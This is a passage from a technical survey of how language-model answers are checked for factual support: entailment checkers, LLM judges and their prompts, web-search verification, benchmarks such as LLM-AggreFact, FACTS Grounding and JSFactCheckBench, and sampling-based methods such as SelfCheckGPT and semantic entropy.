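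Several groups have built on this approach. *FactCG* (2025) uses knowledge graphs to improve the training data, and *ClearCheck* (2025) trains on several tasks at once, according to *InFi-Check* (2026). LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* introduced Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger model from Bespoke Labs that scores 77.4. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best single model on the leaderboard was the same company's nimble-v4-max, which has 27 billion parameters and scores 79.5. A version with 9 billion parameters scores 77.8. The top five models are all "decision models", which give a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

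An even smaller model comes close to these scores. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write a short explanation before its verdict, and it scored 78.1. A version trained with extra scientific and arithmetic examples scored 79.2. However, both were trained on the development half of LLM-AggreFact, so their training covered the same eleven kinds of text as the test, while MiniCheck's did not. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the basic version scored 64.7 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 50.0, which is no better than guessing. A good average on LLM-AggreFact therefore does not guarantee good results on a new subject.

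Small differences on the leaderboard mean very little. GauntletScore, a system that combines three models, is 0.06 points ahead of nimble-v4-max. One of the eleven datasets, AggreFact-CNN, has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises the overall average by 0.08 points. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, say that the two systems are statistically indistinguishable.

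Scores on ExpertQA, a dataset of answers to questions written by experts, have hardly improved. GPT-4 scored 59.2 in 2024, and the best of the leading systems now scores 60.6. The labels or the evidence are probably part of the problem, since much stronger models have made so little progress.

### What a judge's prompt contains

A judge needs the evidence, the text to check, a definition of support and a list of allowed labels. It often also gets the user's question, because an answer like "in 1934" makes no sense without it. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested seven prompts in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* and found that the wording matters a great deal. FACTS Grounding is a Google benchmark in which models write long answers based on a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), and a judge decides whether the document supports the whole answer.

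The simplest prompt instructs the judge to label an answer "Accurate" if the evidence confirms it and "Inaccurate" if the evidence contradicts it or cannot confirm it. A more detailed prompt instructs the judge to go through the answer sentence by sentence and label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not in need of support (for greetings and opinions). For a supported sentence, the judge must also copy out an excerpt that fully entails it. The judge must be strict and may use outside knowledge only if it is trivial.

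For the Curie answer, a judge following the detailed prompt could copy out the lines about the two prizes but would find nothing about the Sorbonne, so it should label the middle sentence unsupported. The last sentence would be contradictory because the passage gives 1934, and one such sentence makes the whole answer inaccurate.

Jacovi and colleagues compared the prompts with human labels on about 400 answers. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 for accurate answers and the F1 for inaccurate ones:

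| Judge | Simple prompt: macro-F1 | Simple prompt: inaccurate answers accepted | Best prompt: macro-F1 | Best prompt: inaccurate answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 48.8 | 95% | 71.5 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 51.5 | 94% | 69.7 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.9 | 73% | 70.2 | 45% |

Two of the three judges accepted nearly everything when given the simple prompt. The sentence-by-sentence prompt was the best for Gemini and GPT-4o but among the worst for Claude, because it led Claude to reject 35% of the accurate answers. A prompt that works for one judge therefore needs retesting before use with another.

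### Reasoning before the verdict

The simple prompt also tells the judge to think step by step, and the detailed one asks for a short reason with each label. Working through the evidence first is meant to reduce careless mistakes, but the results are mixed.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) tested two open models, each with and without training to reason at length, on the eleven LLM-AggreFact datasets. The reasoning version did better on ten datasets for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) but on only five for Qwen 2.5 (32 billion).

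Very small models need training on reasoning, not just a prompt asking for it. When Rao and colleagues prompted the untrained 1-billion-parameter model to reason, its score fell from 55.7 to 51.4. Training on explanations written by GPT-4o-mini raised the score to 78.1, while training on the verdicts alone raised it only to 57.5. They conclude that the reasoning is essential.

That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. The smaller MiniCheck model scores 74.7 without writing any reasoning, so a model of this size can learn the task from labels. The version trained on verdicts alone also scored 21.7 on SciFact, far below the 50 that guessing gives, which suggests that something went wrong in its training or in how it gave its answers.

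ThinknCheck was most accurate when its explanations were of medium length. It tended to accept claims that merely shared words with the document when its explanations were very short, and it rejected too many supported claims when they were very long. Rao and colleagues point out that long explanations may simply be a sign of hard claims.

### One claim at a time or many at once

A judge can check each claim in a separate call or label a whole list in one. Separate calls keep the claims from influencing each other, but the judge has to read the evidence again each time. Tang and colleagues count the comparisons needed for FActScore's biographies. With 26 to 41 claims per biography and five documents per claim, a checker has to make 130 to 205 comparisons for a text of at most 150 words.

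The sentence-by-sentence prompt in FACTS Grounding is a compromise in which the judge reads the document once but labels each sentence separately. For two of the three judges, it did much better than a prompt that asked for a single label. It also used different labels and asked for excerpts, so labelling each sentence may not account for all of the improvement.

In Tang and colleagues' tests, splitting sentences into separate facts before checking them made little difference. GPT-4's score rose from 75.3 to 75.6, and MiniCheck's fell from 74.7 to 73.3. Splitting required two to four times as many checks.

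### Panels of judges

Judges tend to favour their own writing. In FACTS Grounding, models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The benchmark therefore used three judges from different companies and averaged their scores.

Differences in strictness between judges were much larger than this favouritism. On the public half of the benchmark, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 71% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-mini as accurate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 63% and GPT-4o 50%. A published percentage from a single judge can therefore depend as much on the judge as on the model being tested. Rankings are safer, because a strict judge lowers every model's score.

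A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the panel with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the prompt. On 320 new human-labelled answers, each new judge had a macro-F1 of about 65, compared with 60 for GPT-4o. The precision and recall reported for GPT-5 imply that it accepted 49 of 68 inaccurate answers with the old prompt and only 22 with the new one. But it also rejected 69 of 252 accurate answers with the new prompt, up from 18. Its overall accuracy fell from 79% to 72%, below the 79% that a judge would get by accepting every answer. Cheng and colleagues chose the new prompt on the basis of macro-F1, which gives the rarer inaccurate answers the same weight as the accurate ones.

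Averaging works for scoring models, but an annotator needs one label per claim and so a rule for settling disagreements. GauntletScore uses two decision models, and it adds a general language model unless both are confident that the evidence supports the claim. Evidence against a claim counts only if two of the models agree. Hobbs and Hinson compared the panel with its members on 2,992 claims:

| | False support rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
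|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| General model | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| Panel | 22.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |

The panel's lead over the general model is not statistically significant. The panel raises fewer false alarms but misses slightly more unsupported claims.

Agreement within the panel is also a useful sign of which labels to trust. On the full test, both decision models confidently labelled 5,911 of the 29,320 claims as supported by the evidence, and 98.7% of those labels were right. A person checking the results could reasonably leave these claims until last.

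### How the two families compare

Specialised checkers and judges now have similar averages on LLM-AggreFact, but judges seem to adapt better to unfamiliar tasks. On *SHAM-Bench*, for instance, a prompted GPT-5-mini was better at finding faulty sentences than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (F1 of 0.69 against 0.63).

**Paraphrase.** Early entailment models struggled with claims that heavily reword the source. The AggreFact-XSum dataset consists of one-sentence news summaries that do this. In 2024, a model trained only on ANLI scored 60.0 on it, MiniCheck scored 74.3 and GPT-4 scored 76.5. In 2026 nimble-v4-max scored 78.6, so specialised training has closed the gap with GPT-4's 2024 score. Developers still have to choose between a lenient checker, which accepts unsupported claims that borrow the source's wording, and a strict one, which rejects supported claims that reword it. GauntletScore is strict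 and rejects 35% of the supported claims in this dataset.

**Arithmetic.** Suppose a source says that Curie was born in November 1867 and died in July 1934, and the claim is that she died at 66. The source doesn't give her age, so the checker has to subtract the years and notice that she died before her birthday. Rao and colleagues tested this ability by turning school mathematics problems into 2,634 claims, half of them with a wrong result. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B got 51.3% right and ThinknCheck 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. A version of ThinknCheck with extra training, including on 398 examples from the same collection, reached 61.0%. Rao and colleagues did not test a large judge. Large language models solve school problems like these easily, so a judge that reasons first should do far better, but this is an inference, not a measured result.

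Simple rules about numbers are no substitute for an entailment model or judge. GauntletScore's rule, which compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source, caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones.

Checking a claim can take several steps of inference. Tang and colleagues give the example of an interview about airline delays. One speaker, on the airline's side, blames the weather and labour problems, and an expert replies, in effect, that the weather is a fair excuse but labour is not. A summary says that experts disagree with the airlines about both. To catch the mistake, a checker has to connect the two speakers' remarks and split the summary's claim into one about weather and one about labour.

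No dataset in LLM-AggreFact isolates this skill. The closest is WiCE, which uses sentences from Wikipedia that often contain several facts. In 2024, GPT-4 scored 80.4 on WiCE and MiniCheck scored 72.2. The leading decision models now score between 83 and 87, and the general model in GauntletScore's panel scored 81 on a sample. A judge therefore no longer has an advantage, at least for this amount of inference.

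**Other languages.** MiniCheck's training data is entirely in English, and Tang and colleagues had no suitable test for other languages. Kang and colleagues applied SummaC's method to biographies in 19 languages, with Wikipedia as the evidence. In English and Chinese, the entailment scores agreed reasonably well with human labels for whole sentences but poorly for single facts, which is a problem for annotators that split answers into small claims.

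Kang and colleagues conclude that the method fails in languages with little training data. The evidence is indirect, because people checked only the English and Chinese texts. For the other languages, they tested whether comparing a biography with Wikipedia gave similar results to comparing it with other biographies sampled from the same model. The correlation was 0.55 in English and 0.05 in Korean. However, the model often wrote almost nothing in its weaker languages, averaging 0.4 sentences in Ukrainian, so poor texts may explain part of the failure. They did not test prompted judges.

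**Long sources.** All the checkers in Hobbs and Hinson's study did worse on longer documents. Decision model A had a balanced accuracy of 80.2% for sources under 200 words and 74.7% for those of 800 words or more. The panel's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.4%. The documents in FACTS Grounding are longer still, averaging 2,500 tokens, which may be one reason even good judges do poorly there.

The difference between the families is largest on AggreFact-CNN, which pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences. The six single models with the highest averages scored between 64 and 68, while the general model scored 75 on a sample. The length of the claim is as much of a problem here as the length of the source. These summaries are mostly right but have one wrong detail, such as a time or a quantity, and a model that scores the whole summary at once tends to label it as supported.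 GauntletScore was right on 15 of these summaries that decision model A got wrong. In eight of them, it found the error by checking the summary one sentence at a time.

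## Finding the evidence: fixed sources, retrieval and web search

In most of the tests described so far, the checker received the evidence together with the claim. Many annotators have to find the evidence themselves, so their labels depend on where they look and how much they read.

### Three sources of evidence

The meaning of "unsupported" depends on where the evidence comes from. If the user supplies a document, the label means only that this document does not support the claim, and anyone can confirm that by reading the document.

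With a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, a retriever first picks out the passages most relevant to the claim. Some retrievers look for shared words. Others convert the claim and each passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, which lets the retriever also match passages with different wording. The label "unsupported" can then mean either that the collection lacks the fact or that the retriever missed it.

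FActScore checks claims against a single Wikipedia page, which can lack facts that other pages contain. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty which mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page does not support this, but the film's page does. Three people with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies. FActScore agreed with their majority label on 70% of the claims, and SAFE, which searches the web, agreed on 84%.

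Coverage also depends on the subject. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, used a collection of 30.3 million medical passages. The collection contained 90% of the source titles behind SciFact but only 14% of those behind CovidFact, a set of claims about COVID-19 that draws on public web pages.

The open web covers far more than a fixed collection, but no system can search all of it, so "unsupported" means that a limited search found no support. "Supported" is also a weaker label, because web pages can be wrong. According to *HalluLens* (2025), live search suits tests of whether an answer is correct today, while a fixed collection suits tests of whether a model departs from its training data. The choice may matter little for well-documented topics. When *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia retriever in SAFE, the counts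 of unsupported claims had a correlation of 0.82 with the counts from Google.

### SAFE's search loop

Suppose SAFE has to check the claim "Marie Curie was teaching at the Sorbonne in 1911". It would go through these steps:

1. A language model reads the claim and writes a search query, such as "Marie Curie Sorbonne professor 1911".
2. SAFE sends the query to Google through a paid service and keeps the snippets (the few lines of text shown under each result) from the top three results.
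3. The model reads the claim again, together with all the snippets so far, and writes another query. This one might be "when did Marie Curie start teaching in Paris".
4. After five queries, the model reasons about everything it has collected and labels the claim as supported or unsupported.

Later queries are meant to fill gaps left by earlier ones, but Zhao and colleagues found that they often returned the same results. VeriScore, described by Song and colleagues, searches only once, with the claim itself as the query, and uses the titles and snippets of up to ten results as evidence.

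SAFE runs all five searches even if the first one finds enough evidence. In *FIRE*, Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) let the model decide before each search whether it is confident enough to give a verdict. If it isn't, it writes a new query, up to a fixed limit. The model tended to repeat its queries even when prompted not to, so they also tested a rule that ends the search when queries or results become too similar.

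This design saves searches, but it also lets the model give a verdict without searching. The label then depends on the model's memory, and a checker that has learned the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer will not flag it. Xie and colleagues noticed that models were sometimes too confident and tested versions that required at least one or two searches.

### Snippets and full pages

A snippet is a short extract that helps people decide whether to open a page, and it may leave out the sentence that would settle a claim. Zhao and colleagues give one example in which SAFE labelled as unsupported the claim that the Argentine actor Antonio Gasalla has appeared in numerous plays. Gasalla's Wikipedia page describes his stage work over several paragraphs, but the snippets listed mostly films and television programmes. Some also carried Google's note that the words "career" and "plays"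 were missing from the page.

In another case, SAFE rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* received four Academy Award nominations. A snippet gave the film's total of "75 wins & 50 nominations" just before the words "Academy Awards, USA", and SAFE misread this as 50 Academy Award nominations. Further searches did not help because they returned the same snippet.

Snippets can also make a false claim look true. *Give Me More Details* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a claim about mRNA vaccines that circulated on Arabic social media. The claim looked true from the snippets alone, but the full article reported no deaths in the vaccine trials, which showed it was false.

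In a manual check of 100 claims, the snippets contained enough information for a verdict in 46% of cases and the full documents in 82%. People who worked out the verdict themselves were right 40% of the time with snippets and 71% with full documents. The full documents also contain much more irrelevant text, which may be why people did not do even better with them.

Automatic systems face the same trade-off. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) checks scientific claims against the papers they cite. A baseline that read only the abstracts had an F1 of 82.2%. Giving GPT-5.4 the full text lowered F1 to 79.1%, while having the model also judge selected passages raised F1 to 83.3%. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical way to select passages, in which the system downloads the top five pages, cuts them into pieces, and keeps the five pieces whose words best match the claim. The judge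 in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) also selects passages from full pages, and it agreed with people on 88% of claims, compared with 82% for SAFE.

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) show that models can catch more outdated claims when the prompt includes the relevant page. They asked models to check claims that gave athletes' former clubs as their current ones. When the open model Gemma 4 31B had to find the right page among ten search results, it accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims, all without opening a page. When the prompt included the athlete's Wikipedia page, it accepted none. The much smaller Qwen3-8B still accepted 8 of 49 with the page in the prompt, down from 16.

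### Dates and trusted sources

Even a reliable page can be out of date. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but the model answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's own site. It had run one search and opened none of the 18 results.

A label for such a claim needs a reference time, the date on which the claim has to be true. Otherwise, two annotators who search in different months could give opposite labels and both be right. A related safeguard is to limit the age of the evidence; *OpenFC* (2026), for example, gives its checker a cutoff date for evidence.

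Search results also change over time, as *PASS-FC* (2025) points out, and pages disappear. Hu and colleagues found that 58% of the links in a four-year-old dataset no longer worked. *VeriFact* (2025) therefore stores complete web pages, so that researchers can later repeat a test with the same evidence.

Web search also requires deciding which sites to trust. A search may return a page that repeats the answer's mistake, or a fact-checking article that already states the verdict. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) asked its annotators to record whether each source was reliable. Hu and colleagues used a blocklist of misinformation sites and also removed fact-checking sites. A blocklist still admits any unreliable site that isn't on it. An allowlist, which admits only approved sites, avoids this but leaves more true claims without evidence.

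### JSFactCheckBench

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) introduces JSFactCheckBench, a Japanese benchmark that fixes both the reference time and the sources. It uses 85 questions about misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Models drawn from a pool of eleven generated two answers to each question, and the 170 answers yielded 1,913 claims.

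A web search for each claim supplied up to ten pages from an allowlist of 1,397 domains. The list covers government, universities, companies, news organisations and sites that Japanese Wikipedia often cites, but leaves out two fact-checking sites. Three annotators read the pages and decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. They judged each claim as of the search date, unless the claim gave its own date.

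The annotators also recorded how each claim related to the question. For example, the false claim "Calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee" answers the question directly, while a remark about the cost of hospital treatment is supplementary. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers. The work cost about $7.50 per claim, or roughly $85 for an average answer of 11 claims.

If one annotator found evidence and the other two did not, the first annotator's label stood. This is reasonable because people can miss evidence when they search, but one person's misreading can then become the official label. Two more annotators relabelled 50 claims, and both agreed with the original label on 94% of them. They already had the quoted passage, so this tested how people read the evidence but not how well they found it.

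Six models then labelled the 1,738 claims that evidence could in principle settle. The table gives their macro-F1, averaged over the three labels, when the prompt stated the reference time:

| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | Page containing it | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.418 | 0.684 | 0.582 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.437 | 0.666 | 0.654 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.474 | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.618 |
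| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.489 | 0.745 | 0.664 | 0.584 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.557 | 0.776 | 0.716 | 0.705 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.593 | 0.761 | 0.726 | 0.707 |

All six models did worse when they had to find the passage themselves. For GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, most of the drop in accuracy came from being given the whole page instead of the passage, and choosing among pages lowered it by only another 0.01 to 0.02. The four small open models lost more at that last step. The single page and the set of ten extracts each contained up to about 6,000 characters, so the extra difficulty probably came from choosing between sources, not from reading more text. Real searches are harder still because they can miss the deciding passage, which the ten extracts always included.

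All six models were also less accurate on direct answers than on supplementary claims. With the full page as evidence, the gap ranged from 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points and was statistically significant for three models. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall accuracy at 74.6%, but it labelled only 67.0% of direct answers correctly, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.1. Overall accuracy mostly reflects performance on supplementary claims, because they are far more common.

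Stating the reference time changed scores by at most 0.063, although the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. The effect was significant for three of the six models.

Showing the model the original question and the whole answer had a much larger effect. All four open models then labelled far too many claims as supported. For LLM-jp-4 with the deciding passage, the share labelled as supported rose from 54% to 93%, even though the prompt included a warning that the answer might be wrong. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 were much less affected. With a small model, putting any missing context into the claim itself is therefore safer than showing the model the whole answer.

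### Contradicted, not found and not checkable

The annotators labelled 13% of the 1,913 claims as refuted and 29% as lacking enough evidence. Another 9% were impossible to check. An annotator with only two labels would call all of these "unsupported" and report a rate of 51%, even though the evidence contradicts only 13% of the claims.

**Contradicted** applies only when the evidence conflicts with the claim, as with the wrong year for Curie's death. *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs the judge not to mark a claim as contradicted just because the evidence doesn't mention it, because otherwise the judge labels too many claims as false.

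Negative claims are harder to fit into this scheme. One claim in JSFactCheckBench is that Japan's weather agency has not announced that extreme heat will begin in April 2024. The annotators labelled such claims as supported if none of the pages mentioned the event. That is reasonable only if the search would probably have found any announcement that existed.

The label **No evidence found** describes the result of a search, so a better search may change it. Niwa and colleagues give the example of a claim that a person named Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994. The claim is specific and either true or false, but the retrieved pages may not give the time of birth. Only two claims in the benchmark had no pages to read, so this label nearly always meant that the pages did not show whether the claim was true.

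**Not checkable** means that no search could settle the claim. The category includes value judgements, hypothetical statements, a model's remarks about what it can or cannot do, and vague comparisons. For example, the claim that Japan spends "a large budget" on scholarships for international students is not checkable because it gives no amount.

Many systems combine these categories. VeriScore, like MiniCheck, does not separate contradicted claims from inconclusive ones, because Song and colleagues found very few contradictions. OpenFC has a separate label for conflicting evidence but groups vague claims with those for which it found no evidence. Wang and colleagues count unresolved conflicts as "not enough information". Two systems can therefore report different rates of unsupported claims even if they read the same pages in the same way.

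### Where checking fails on medical answers

Huang and colleagues studied how the process fails on MedExpert, which contains 540 questions and answers about mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians had marked the errors in the answers. Their system split each answer into claims and retrieved ten passages for each claim. A judge then labelled the claim as supported, refuted, no evidence or ambiguous (meaning the evidence conflicted).

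Five clinicians first rechecked the 225 sentences that the original annotators had marked as wrong, and kept only 86 as factual errors. Specialists evidently find these judgements difficult too. With the best retriever, GPT-5.4 labelled at least one claim as refuted in 22 of the 86 sentences, a recall of 26%. Counting "no evidence" as an error raised recall to 42%, and also counting "ambiguous" raised it to 56%, while precision fell from 56% to 47%. GPT-5.4 labelled every claim as supported in the remaining 38 of the 86 sentences.

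To find out why, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify the faults in 200 passages from each of four retrievers and 281 explanations from each of six judges. The middle column gives the figures for the retriever and the judge with the fewest faults overall (Qwen3-Embedding-8B and GPT-5.4), and the right-hand column gives the range across all systems.

| Fault | Best system | All systems |
|---|---|---|
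| **Retrieved passages** | | |
| Irrelevant to the claim | 14.0% | 14.0–35.0% |
| Only partly on the same topic | 29.5% | 28.5–32.0% |
| Too broad or narrow, such as a different patient group | 56.0% | 56.0–71.5% |
| Weak source, such as a very small study | 46.5% | 28.0–62.0% |
| On topic, but neither affirms nor contradicts the claim | 41.0% | 41.0–55.0% |
| Badly cut from its source | 4.5% | 0–9.0% |
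| **Judges' explanations** | | |
| Overlooks relevant passages | 3.2% | 3.2–20.6% |
| Relies on off-topic or weak passages | 0.4% | 0.4–6.0% |
| Misreads a passage | 1.4% | 1.4–16.0% |
| Concludes more than the evidence allows | 6.4% | 6.4–22.1% |
| Fails to reconcile conflicting passages | 2.5% | 2.5–10.3% |
| Lacks clinical reasoning | 1.8% | 1.8–3.2% |
| Too confident | 2.8% | 2.8–15.3% |
| Not confident enough | 2.5% | 1.1–6.0% |
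| Label contradicts the explanation | 0.4% | 0–1.8% |
| Uses information from outside the passages | 0% | 0–2.8% |

Only 14.5% of the passages from the best retriever were free of faults, compared with 89% of GPT-5.4's explanations. Most claims may still have had good evidence, since each had ten passages and one good passage may be enough.

The figures for passages are also more reliable. Claude's labels agreed well with human annotators' labels for passages (kappa 0.86), but only moderately for explanations (0.57). They agreed even less on whether a judge had used the right passages (0.26).

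A better retriever changed the labels more than it improved the detection of errors. Replacing MedCPT, a retriever trained on medical searches, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B cut "no evidence" labels from 26% to 8%, but most of the relabelled claims became "supported". Recall of errors rose from 20% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4 used eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, but recall was 26% at both.

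Huang and colleagues conclude that retrieving evidence and then judging it has fundamental limits for open-ended medical answers. The study had only 86 errors to find, so it could have missed moderate improvements. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4's recall, for example, runs from 18% to 36%. Still, none of the changes they tested came close to finding most of the errors.

Searching the web instead of the medical collection lowered recall to 17%. For example, one answer equated dizziness on standing with orthostatic hypotension. A clinician had marked this as wrong because orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis. GPT-5.4 correctly refuted the claim when it used the medical collection, which defined the condition as a measured drop in blood pressure. But when Google returned a snippet from UCLA Health, a university hospital system, that used the two terms interchangeably, GPT-5.4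 labelled the claim as supported.

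## Labelling without outside evidence: comparing several sampled answers

When there is no source to check a claim against, or searching for one is impractical, another approach is to ask the model the same question several more times and treat any claim that the new answers do not repeat as suspect. This works because a language model normally chooses its next word partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt can differ. A model that has learned when Marie Curie died will probably give 1934 every time, but it may give a different year in each answer when asked about an obscure chemist.

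Qi and colleagues call such methods reference-free. Their "unsupported" label means only that the model does not reliably repeat the claim across sampled answers. The label does not directly measure faithfulness or factual correctness, although researchers usually test these methods on how well they predict factual errors.

### SelfCheckGPT

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, sampled 20 further answers to each prompt and compared every sentence of the original answer with each of them. They tried five ways of comparing. The entailment variant takes a sampled answer as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. It ignores the neutral score and averages the contradiction score over the $N$ samples:

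$$S(r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{p_c(A_n,r)}{p_e(A_n,r)+p_c(A_n,r)}$$

Here $r$ is the sentence, $A_n$ is the $n$th sampled answer, and $p_e$ and $p_c$ are the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. If four of five samples give 1934 as the year Curie died and one gives 1935, the sentence "She died in 1935" scores about 0.8.

Ignoring the neutral score is misleading when a sample doesn't mention the claim. With the made-up scores given earlier for the Sorbonne claim (0.06 for entailment, 0.04 for contradiction and 0.90 for neutral), the formula gives 0.40, which looks like moderate disagreement. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* later found that the plain entailment probability, which is low when a sample doesn't mention the claim, worked better for all five models tested.

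The prompt variant replaces the entailment model with a judge that checks whether each sampled answer, read separately, supports the sentence. A "yes" counts as 0 and a "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average across the sampled answers.

To test the variants, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and labelled the 1,908 sentences by hand. About 73% contained an error, and 40% were entirely invented. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and their agreement on whether each contained an error had a kappa of 0.75. The first two columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The last column gives the correlation with human scores for whole passages.

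| Method | Finding sentences with errors | Finding accurate sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average word probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Rarest word, counted across the samples | 85.6 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
| Entailment variant | 92.5 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| Prompt variant | 93.4 | 67.1 | 0.78 |

Guessing scores 73, which makes a score of 93 less impressive. In a harder test, Manakul and colleagues left out the passages that were invented throughout and looked only for entirely invented sentences. The prompt variant scored 53.2 on this test, compared with 29.7 for guessing.

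When the judge read the opening paragraph of the person's actual Wikipedia article instead of the samples, the correlation for passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Using 4 samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76, and it reduced the judge calls needed for a typical eight-sentence passage from 160 to 32.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, extended it to longer answers. For a single question, it has three steps:

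1. Sample several answers. Farquhar and colleagues use ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other. The entailment model or judge also sees the question, so it can match "1934" with "She died in 1934".
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are spread over them.

If $k$ is the number of answers, $m$ the number of groups and $n_i$ the number of answers in group $i$, the entropy is

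$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{n_i}{k}$$

Suppose a model answers "When did Marie Curie die?" five times, saying 1934 four times and 1935 once. The entropy of these answers is $-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)$, or about 0.50 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Five different years would give $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, and five identical years would give 0. The maximum grows with the number of samples, $k$, so *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by $\ln k$. The first two scores then become about 0.31 and 1.

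This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. If word probabilities are also available, the system can add up the probabilities of the answers in each group instead. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two lowers it to 0.33, which better reflects the model's combined probability of 0.9 for Paris.

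Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, with answers about a sentence long. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy calculated without grouping the answers averaged 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the models' internal activations. The models were open models from 2023 with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

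The entropy applies to the question rather than to any particular answer, so in the Curie example it is 0.50 whether the user saw 1934 or 1935. SelfCheckGPT would give the two answers very different scores because most of the samples contradict 1935.

### From one question to a long answer

Sampling a whole biography again does not give answers that can be grouped this way, because one version may cover the person's family where another covers their career. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions. For "Marie Curie died in 1935", the process would be:

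1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer, such as "In what year did Marie Curie die?"
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The system groups these three answers together with the original claim and computes the entropy.
5. It averages the entropy over the six questions.

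Including the original claim with the new answers makes the score depend on whether the claim matches them. If all three new answers are 1934, a claim of 1935 forms a second group and gives an entropy of 0.56, while a claim of 1934 gives 0. If more than half of the new answers are refusals, such as "unknown", the system assigns the maximum entropy.

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The researchers labelled 105 of the 150 claims in the biographies true and 45 false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the newly sampled answers. However, when the 20% of claims ranked most suspect by each method were discarded, the claims that remained were slightly more accurate for the baseline that included the sampled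 answers. With only 45 false claims, small differences could easily be due to chance. The main source of error was the question-writing step, which sometimes produced questions that missed the point of the claim.

### Counting the calls

Ten answers to one question form 45 pairs, so checking every pair in both directions takes 90 entailment checks. Kuhn and colleagues reduce this by comparing each new answer with only one member of each existing group. This takes 18 checks if all ten answers agree, but still takes 90 if they all differ. The entailment model is small, so generating the answers usually takes more computation than comparing them.

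Long answers multiply the work. The table shows what a 35-claim biography would need under the settings that Farquhar and colleagues and *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* used:

| Method | Extra language model calls | Entailment checks |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each claim with ten sampled biographies | 11 | 350 |
| Pool the claims from ten sampled biographies in a graph | about 31 | about 1,050 |
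| One question per claim, six answers each | 246 | 175 |
| Six questions per claim, three answers each | 701 | up to 2,520 |

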